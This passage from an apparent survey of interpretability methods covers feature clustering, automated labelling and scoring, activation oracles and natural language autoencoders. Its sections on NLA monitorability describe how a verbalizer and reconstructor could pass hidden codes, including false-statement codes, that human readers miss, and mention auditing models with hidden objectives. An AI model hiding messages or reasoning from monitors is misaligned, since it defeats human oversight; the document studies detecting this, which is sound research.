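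To test a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues built its pattern from half of the members and checked whether the pattern distinguished the other half from random tokens. Average AUROC ranged from 0.985 to 1.000 across the eight catalogues. These scores are weak evidence because the method had already grouped the members by their similar signs before the researchers split them. The concept counts depend on the threshold for merging, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are not totals. For one comparison, they merged a catalogue for Gemma down to 16,000 concepts.

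That comparison is more informative, because it used subjects, professions and languages that the method had not seen. A classifier using one concept identified the right category 83.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for one using a single SAE feature. With 50 concepts the score was 94.6%, and with 50 SAE features it was 94.4%. The clusters therefore contain information about documents, although a single cluster is less likely than an SAE feature to match a whole topic.

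In models with random weights, only one group passed, and it contained "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". In another test, flipping the signs for a concept such as animals or colours usually made words for that concept much less likely, while flipping the same number of random signs had a smaller effect. This shows that the signs affect the model's output, but the researchers chose these concepts by hand, so the test does not validate the unlabelled clusters.

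The method is also limited by the vocabulary. It uses tokens in isolation, so it cannot find a concept that arises only from several words together. A protein model with 20 amino acids as its tokens would have too few to provide the 60 neighbours the method needs.

### When to use clusters and when to use directions

Standard clustering puts each activation in one group, while a dictionary can assign it many features at once. If a layer represents ten independent yes-or-no properties of a picture, they can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Clustering needs 1,024 groups to capture every combination, while a dictionary needs only ten atoms. If each picture instead belongs to exactly one of ten categories, ten clusters describe the data well, and a dictionary would allow combinations that never occur. Dictionaries therefore suit properties that combine freely or vary in strength, and clusters suit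 categories that exclude one another.

Real activations often have both kinds of structure. Shafran and colleagues describe each activation as a cluster's centre plus a shift along ten directions specific to that cluster:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

Here μ_k is the centre of cluster k, the columns of W_k are its directions, and z measures how far the activation lies along each direction. For instance, in a cluster about genres, one direction leads towards fantasy and another towards television. The ten directions can be rotated together without changing the fit, so an analyst should interpret the space they span rather than each direction separately.

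The researchers tested whether the cluster centres or the directions held the information that Gemma uses to answer questions. For a city's continent, the centres alone gave 86% accuracy, the same as centres and directions together. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy dropped from 80% to 39% without the directions. An analyst who looked only at cluster membership would have missed much of the information about the answer's position.

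Shafran and colleagues also rated how much of each description people could interpret, and got 0.96 for their method and 0.29 for SAEs. The two scores are hard to compare because the tests differed. People judged the shifts within clusters by whether an activation's neighbours shared a concept that distant members lacked, while a language model judged whether an existing description of each SAE feature fitted the text.

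An SAE can act as a clustering method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses one with a deliberately small dictionary to sort sentences from models' written reasoning into types. The dictionary's size sets the number of reasoning types, and the limit on active atoms sets how many of them one sentence can contain.

Dictionaries also avoid the assumption that each example depends on a single skill. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) learned 500 directions from a Gemma model's gradients on 5,000 training examples. Rosser scored each direction's coherence by how similar the gradients were among the examples that used it most, and only 43 directions scored above 0.1. The most coherent directions grouped examples by type of task, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar, rather than by subject.

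Changing the model's weights along the direction for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%. This direction's coherence was only 0.103, compared with 0.725 for the highest-scoring direction, so a direction with low coherence can still have a large effect. The results also depended heavily on the sparsity penalty. A typical direction covered about half of the examples when the penalty was ten times weaker, and no example used any direction when it was ten times stronger.

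### Groups in data that has none

K-means returns K groups even when the data has no distinct clusters. Given the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and K = 2, it splits them near the middle, although they are evenly spaced.

People who read the groups may not notice the problem. Shafran and colleagues let their annotators answer "no pattern", but neither the people nor the language model often did. This may be because the clusters were good, or because readers found themes in them as easily as they do in arbitrary directions.

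A stability test repeats the clustering with different starting centres, or on random subsets of the data, and measures how often items that shared a cluster still share one. The restaurant reviews with K = 3 fail this test. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the starting centres and found that completely random ones often led to poor solutions with the centres bunched together. They measured the fit and the spread of the centres but did not measure whether the same clusters came back.

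Clusters can be stable even when the data has no real groups. For example, k-means set to find two clusters will split the numbers from 1 to 100 near the middle every time. The analyst therefore also needs a null model, which here means comparison data without groups. One option is to generate artificial activations from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and spread as the real ones, cluster them the same way, and check whether the real clusters are clearly tighter. The random groups and random weights in the Bag-of-Dims study serve a similar purpose.

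Doimo's method can also return a single group. It uses the distances between neighbouring activations to estimate their density, then identifies peaks that chance fluctuations are unlikely to explain. The single cluster at layer 34 of ResNet152 therefore reflects the network's activations, whereas k-means with K = 2 would have returned two clusters there.

A stable group may still reflect a pattern in the inputs that the network does not use, so the analyst also needs to intervene on the network. Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards a cluster's centre and had a language model judge whether the resulting text was fluent and matched the cluster's description. For Gemma, the median score for clusters was about twice that for SAE features. Naming a concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

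## Turning a direction or a cluster into words

At first, researchers named directions and clusters by hand, reading the inputs that activate each one and looking for what those inputs have in common. A single SAE can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers now usually have a language model write the labels.

The usual method builds on *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI researchers showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated one neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly,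 and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

### The naming pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted this method to SAEs. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the target model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, select 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it. Mark the active tokens and list how strongly each one activates the feature.
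3. Have the labeller, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short description of what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, and test how well it can predict the feature's activity on other passages.

The same steps work for a cluster, with membership in place of activation. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

The sample of text limits which features the labeller can describe. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated on the sample of 10 million tokens, and another 15% activated at most 200 times.

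The choice of passages in the second step affects how specific the name is. Suppose a feature responds strongly to wedding speeches and weakly to any speech. A labeller that sees only the strongest examples will write "wedding speeches", which is wrong about most of the feature's activity. If the activations are instead sorted into ten groups by strength and examples are taken from each, the labeller might write "people talking", which covers all the examples but also a great deal of text that doesn't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues found that names based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weak activations. A test that uses only strong activations would not reveal these misses.

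### Scoring a description

Paulo and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The last column gives the rank correlation with those ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | What it tests | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Can the scorer tell whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature? | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Can the scorer predict the activation on every token? | 0.60 |
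| Detection | Can the scorer tell whether a passage activates the feature? | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Does the description make activating passages easier to predict? | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Does an embedding model place the description near activating passages? | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection cost about a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, and the two methods catch different errors. A description that names the right word but not the context where it matters can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues also scored descriptions by how well they predict the effect of changing the feature. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test, which supports using output-based methods such as VocabProj and TokenChange alongside input-based labels.

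Researchers now use the pipeline routinely. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes naming and scoring 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. Each test used 50 passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 that did not activate it.

### Hits and false alarms

A broad name can do well on such a test even if it is uninformative. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions, labels as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to code in one programming language, Dart.

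Suppose a scorer tests both names on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. It then repeats the test, replacing the random passages with 50 about web development in other languages. The counts below are invented. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects.

| | "Web development" | "Dart code" |
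|---|---|---|
| Hits among 50 activating passages | 48 | 45 |
| False alarms among 50 random passages | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| False alarms among 50 related passages | 47 | 3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The worse name scores higher on the first test but does little better than guessing on the second. The first test is also unrealistic because half of its passages activate the feature. If 10,000 passages in a million are about web development and only 100 of those activate the feature, someone who used the broad name to predict activation would be wrong about 99 of every 100 web development passages. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways of choosing the non-activating passages.

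### When the name fits the examples but not the feature

*SAEExplainer* also describes a feature whose standard label is "third-person singular verbs". The feature activates on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits every example the labeller saw, because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but other such verbs do not activate the feature.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neurons activate on all the inputs their explanations describe, and on no others. For instance, a neuron explained as "years between 2000 and 2003" should respond to 2001 but not to 1999. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations implied.

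The name given to a feature can also depend on the text used to find its strongest examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron in this early language model may seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. Its strongest examples can suggest different concepts in different datasets. Directions that combine several neurons have the same problem. The researchers trace it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that any ordinary dataset covers. Labelling a feature separately on several datasets and comparing the names is therefore a useful check.

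Even a good score may have little to do with the name. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the activating passages had their strongest token exactly in the middle, so the marks in these passages nearly always included the middle token, while those in the other passages almost never did. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without reading any descriptions, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did read them. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. A rule that only counts the marks, and does not depend on the least certain part of the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

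Chen found no sign that the scorers used the position of the marks, but few passages could have revealed this. He could not rule out that they used the number of marks. For the one scorer he tested, features ranked similarly with and without the position cue, so published rankings may still be sound. But a score of 0.84 means little by itself if a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Chen also found that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software gives the labeller 10 of the 50 activating passages that it later uses in the test.

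A simple control is to give the scorer another feature's description. Chen did this for simulation, using passages cut at random positions so that the strongest token could be anywhere. One commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right description and 0.013 when given a wrong one. The descriptions were informative, though far from complete.

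Some newer labellers test the names they propose. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them against the SAE and revises them. This should catch names like "web development", since even one text that fits the name but doesn't activate the feature casts doubt on it. However, the agent still has to propose the right explanation.

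### Concepts the labeller does not have

A labeller can offer only concepts it already has. This is clearest when it must choose from a fixed list. *Discover-then-Name*, by Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, for example, trained an SAE on CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". It then named each SAE direction after the nearest of the 20,000 most common English words.

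Two directions were named "bridge". When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list of candidate names, each direction received the more precise name. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague", a city with a well-known arch bridge, and "lisbon", a city with a well-known suspension bridge. The directions had not changed. An analyst who saw only "lisbon" could easily have concluded that the network recognises the city.

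Rao and colleagues found that names closer to their directions were more accurate, so a large distance is some warning that the name may be wrong. The direction may have no coherent meaning, or the list may lack the right word.

The same ambiguity arises when a language model writes the descriptions. OpenAI noted that some neurons may represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. These neurons would get low scores, but so would neurons that respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A more capable labeller may not help much. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B and those by a person, although the researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama. The features were found in ordinary web text, which is familiar to all three labellers.

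*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that learns its own concepts and uses them to choose a category. People still have to inspect the concepts to name them. The researchers suggest that a model trained on images and text could name them instead, but warn that this may work less well where that model lacks knowledge, which is where unsupervised concept models are mainly meant to be used.

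In one test from their study of 72 participants, people saw several images that activated the same concept, plus an intruder that they had to pick out. They were up to 25 percentage points more accurate with the new model's concepts than with an earlier model's. People can pass this test by seeing what the images share, even if they have no word for it. Participants also gave more similar names to the new model's concepts, but this is weaker evidence because people may agree on the nearest familiar word even when the network's concept is different.

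### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed marking a machine's "sentiment" as a new word, also showed how to create a word that the model itself can use. They add a token to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token as input. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

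Two of their three demonstrations taught the model a human concept. When told to "ensure" that an answer had 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, Gemma never kept to the requested length. It kept to the length much more often when a new word replaced "ensure". A second new word made Gemma's answers more varied. When asked to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number. The second word raised this chance substantially.

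The third demonstration conveyed a concept from the model to humans, which is the direction that matters for interpretation. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and rated them. The researchers trained a word on the highest- and lowest-rated answers, so that it stood for "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. A request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" produced a refusal, which fits the low ratings Gemma often gave refusals. The researchers still had to read the answers to learn what the word revealed about Gemma's standards.

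In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven known concepts and asked Gemma for a description and synonyms of each word. They then replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or synonyms and checked whether the effect was the same. The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each one reproduced. Values above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

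| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an early experiment, one synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it shortens the models' answers but doesn't suggest brevity to people.

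"Lack" also illustrates the main objection to new words. Someone could use it to get short answers and still be wrong about why it works. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words do not show whether an explanation reflects what the model is doing. They consider a word successful if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model. An analyst who wants to understand the concept needs a further test, such as predicting which of two unseen answers Gemma will rate as better. In the follow-up, the researchers could judge Gemma's descriptions only because they already knew what the words were supposed to mean.

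Later work has focused more on controlling models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats new words as a way to change a model's behaviour while training fewer parameters than fine-tuning does. The follow-up included one concept without an ordinary name, answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma learned a word for it that could be combined with words for "shorter" and "more numerical", but a person can't tell from the word what such answers have in common.

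### Retrieving comparison texts

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether it is necessary to train a dictionary at all. Their method, HARP, stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. To interpret a new activation, a language-model agent, which does not see the text that produced it, does the following:

1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads their texts.
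2. It proposes a theme that the texts share, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme, usually subtracting the average of some that don't, to get a direction for it.
4. It removes this direction from the original activation and searches again. If music no longer dominates the results, it accepts the theme and looks for the next one.

An analyst can read the retrieved texts and check the name against them. The researchers compared HARP with an SAE and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The secret-word test used 20 versions of Gemma whose outputs hint at a word but never include it, and the researchers counted closely related guesses as correct.

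| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUROC) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, against closely related texts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Guessing a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Telling which gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

In the detection and gender tests, the agent started with a concept to look for. Only the secret-word test and a test of finding a passage's main themes required it to come up with a name. A language-model judge rated HARP above both rivals at finding themes. The oracle was better at guessing secret words, although the paper's abstract lists eliciting secrets among HARP's wins. HARP needed only one search per secret word, which suggests that the oracle's training added little on this task.

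The detection results are also evidence about automated labels. Each concept was the existing label of an SAE feature, and the SAE's score came from that feature. An AUROC of 0.70 therefore means the feature was a mediocre predictor of whether a text fitted the feature's label. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because it used the feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt or answer, so a single stray activation could count as a detection.

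HARP depends on what is in its database. It did badly on summaries of bills in the US Congress until the researchers added a small set of legal documents. Adding them was much easier than retraining an SAE, but the researchers knew what to add because they knew the passages were about legislation. With an unfamiliar network, an analyst might not know what was missing. The agent also has to put the shared theme into words, so, like any other labeller, it is limited by what it knows. If the database held protein sequences, HARP could retrieve similar ones, but the agent would need to know enough biology to recognise what they had in common.

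## Explanations in text that must reconstruct the activation

The labelling methods described so far use a language model to identify what a set of texts has in common. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns a single activation into a written description. Its training score depends on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

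An NLA works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it describes an activation in English instead of as a list of feature strengths. It finds and names features in one step, so nobody has to label them afterwards.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The first of the two models, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model given a fixed instruction to describe a vector. At one position in the instruction, the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in total.

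The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model without the layers that come after the activation's own layer. It reads the description and nothing else. A learned linear formula then converts its last activation into an estimate of the original one. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the estimate, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the score depends only on the activation's direction. They report the result as explained variance, the measure also used for SAEs.

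This formula has no term for whether the text is in English, true or readable by humans. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from two plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never seen an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as explained variance rose.

They therefore begin with supervised training on summaries. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. They then ask Claude Opus 4.5, which sees the shortened text but not the activation, to list the four or five features that a language model would rely on most to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This stage usually gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

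The second stage needs no summaries. The reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary regression, since the correct activation is known for every description. The reconstruction error cannot be differentiated through the verbalizer's word choices, so the researchers train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. By the end of this stage, explained variance reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

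A penalty keeps the text readable. It measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the first stage, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Gibberish that rebuilt the activation perfectly would earn a high reward for reconstruction but also incur a large penalty, because the earlier verbalizer would almost never have written it. The penalty preserves the verbalizer's earlier way of writing but does not make its descriptions more accurate.

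Claude's summaries thus act somewhat like a prior list. They set what sort of thing an explanation describes, though not which concepts it can mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persists through the second stage.

NLAs also require a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is several hundred tokens long, so describing the activation at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

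### Activation oracles

The activation oracle compared with HARP also turns activations into text, but it learns from questions with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. The rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations it was given.

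The oracles could answer some questions whose answers were not in the text. The researchers trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models correctly answered questions about facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles did at least as well as the best competing method. The oracles also often guessed wrong, and their training did not teach them to express uncertainty.

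The larger problem with using an oracle on an unfamiliar network is that someone has to supply the questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian appeared in the NLA's explanations long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, which might have been a cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. If someone had thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, it could have confirmed this.

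An oracle can also guess from the question. It can give a plausible answer about whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed scores by about ten percentage points. An NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is therefore better evidence than an oracle's agreement with a suggestion, although the NLA may also be guessing.

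### Tests for hidden codes

An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that human readers would not notice, for instance one based on the order of passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening each explanation to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

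Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result with an NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen, which had not been trained with the verbalizer and reconstructor, reworded 60 explanations without changing their meaning, though it is not a fully independent rewriter because the NLA started from the same base model. The median rewording moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as substituting the explanation of another conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so word order matters, as it does in ordinary English. About one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

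These tests can miss a code that consists of false statements. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. Suppose the verbalizer writes "mirror" whenever the item for sale is a lamp. The reconstructor can learn what "mirror" stands for, and it can still reconstruct the activation from a paraphrase that mentions a mirror. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto exposed them by switching to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded statements on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. The artificial setting may make codes more likely, but the results show that an NLA can pass a paraphrase test even when its words don't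 have their ordinary meanings.

### Invented details

A more common problem is confabulation, in which an NLA's explanation includes false claims about the text. For a text about a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the original texts. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names, and claims about specific details, such as quotations, were right least often. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

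Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. However, the ten explanations are not independent evidence, because the activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all. A mistake that the verbalizer tends to make could recur too.

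Reconstruction error is slightly useful for telling true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns held only on average, so the test is weak evidence about any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and the writing got worse.

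All of these checks concern claims about the input text. If an explanation says the text mentions a certain king, an analyst can read the text to check. The analyst has no such way to check claims about what the model is planning or trying to hide, and nobody knows whether those claims are wrong more or less often than claims about the text.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can test a claim about the model's processing by editing the explanation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to finish, whose first line was about a carrot and ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had already chosen its rhyme.

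The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. They then changed Claude's real activation at the line break to

h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With α at 0.5 or above, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme at all, although it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

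Since the edited text contains "mouse", the direction might only make that word more likely. Another experiment reduces this problem. The user asked Claude for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always picked an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Claude with the difference as before. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction of the same kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what Claude believed about the situation.

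Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading. The direction carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond as it would to a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers lose points. In that case the experiment shows that the reconstructor can write a message the model responds to, but not that the original activation contained a belief about rewards rather than a record of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

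### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

The main criticism of NLAs is that the score may not depend on everything an explanation claims. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims: that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. An intervention could distinguish between the claims about softening and social class, because only the softening claim implies that strengthening the state will make bad news gentler.

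A reconstruction score therefore rewards a description for picking out the right activation, whether or not the description is true. Šekrst and Geld find support for this in the deletion experiment, where false claims on the right subject helped the reconstruction. A description that names the wrong king, for example, still indicates the right dynasty. If the score measured truth, false claims should lower it equally, however close they are to the subject.

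The argument shows that explanations can be false despite a high score, but it doesn't show that most of them are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew some of what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The explanations became more informative during training in all five, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they provide little evidence about whether NLAs reveal anything beyond that text.

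In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner changed the summaries used in the first stage of training. For one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, they used summaries containing only implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an explained variance of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA. A language model judged 99.3% of its statements implausible. The same judge rated only 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's statements plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The judge may have been too strict, but the nearly equal explained variance is strong evidence that reconstruction does little to remove false statements.

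Denamganaï measured the same weakness by testing each explanation against false ones. The reconstructor turned every candidate into an activation, and the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one was selected. Some of the false candidates were explanations of other conversations. Others were matched rivals, which kept almost all of the original wording but changed one claim. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright".

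| False explanation | How often the original beat it |
|---|---|
| Explanation of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Matched rival with one false claim | 60.2% |
| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

Guessing would give 50%. The figure for matched rivals comes from 35 conversations and one released NLA, with a standard error of 6.7%, so the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 73%. The explanations identified their activations perfectly, but they favoured a true claim over a specific false one only slightly more often than guessing would.

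The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token of the explanation moves the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, so the error barely changes. Similarly, someone 14 steps from a lamp who takes one step sideways is still only about 14.04 steps away. A matched rival increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while the explanation of another conversation increased it by almost 24. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, far more than a false claim in the original wording did.

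The comparison favours the NLA in two respects. It uses the verbalizer's own training partner as the judge, and it compares candidates with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. NLAs often invent details, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, and failing to choose between those is not an error. The test covers only claims that can be checked against the conversation, so claims about the model's plans remain untested.

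Dingeto found a similar insensitivity in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words but changed little when he paraphrased the explanation. The score therefore seems to depend on the gist of an explanation. All three of these studies used NLAs for the same small model, and NLAs for larger models may convey details better.

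Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, then checking them by other means. They did this when they looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, and when they audited a model with a hidden objective. They also warn that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activation that produced it. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less guarded and has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that people who read only the announcement will treat an explanation as testimony, or assume that a model has done nothing wrong because the explanation doesn't mention it.

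### Proposed remedies

Šekrst and Geld propose changing how explanations are reported. They want researchers to put statements that identify an activation in one field and statements about what it does in another, and to treat the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. Researchers would also publish the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest. Denamganaï would change the training by adding a reward for preferring true explanations to matched alternatives. This requires explanations known to be true, which are easy to get for claims about a text but hard to get for claims about a model's intentions.

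Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested changes to NLAs for Qwen3-8B. The standard verbalizer receives the activation from one layer at one position, so it misses information stored elsewhere. They gave it the activations of 28 layers at once, plus a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier positions. To reduce the compute needed for long transcripts, they also trained a version that can describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging helps with information present throughout a passage but hurts with information that appears at a single token.

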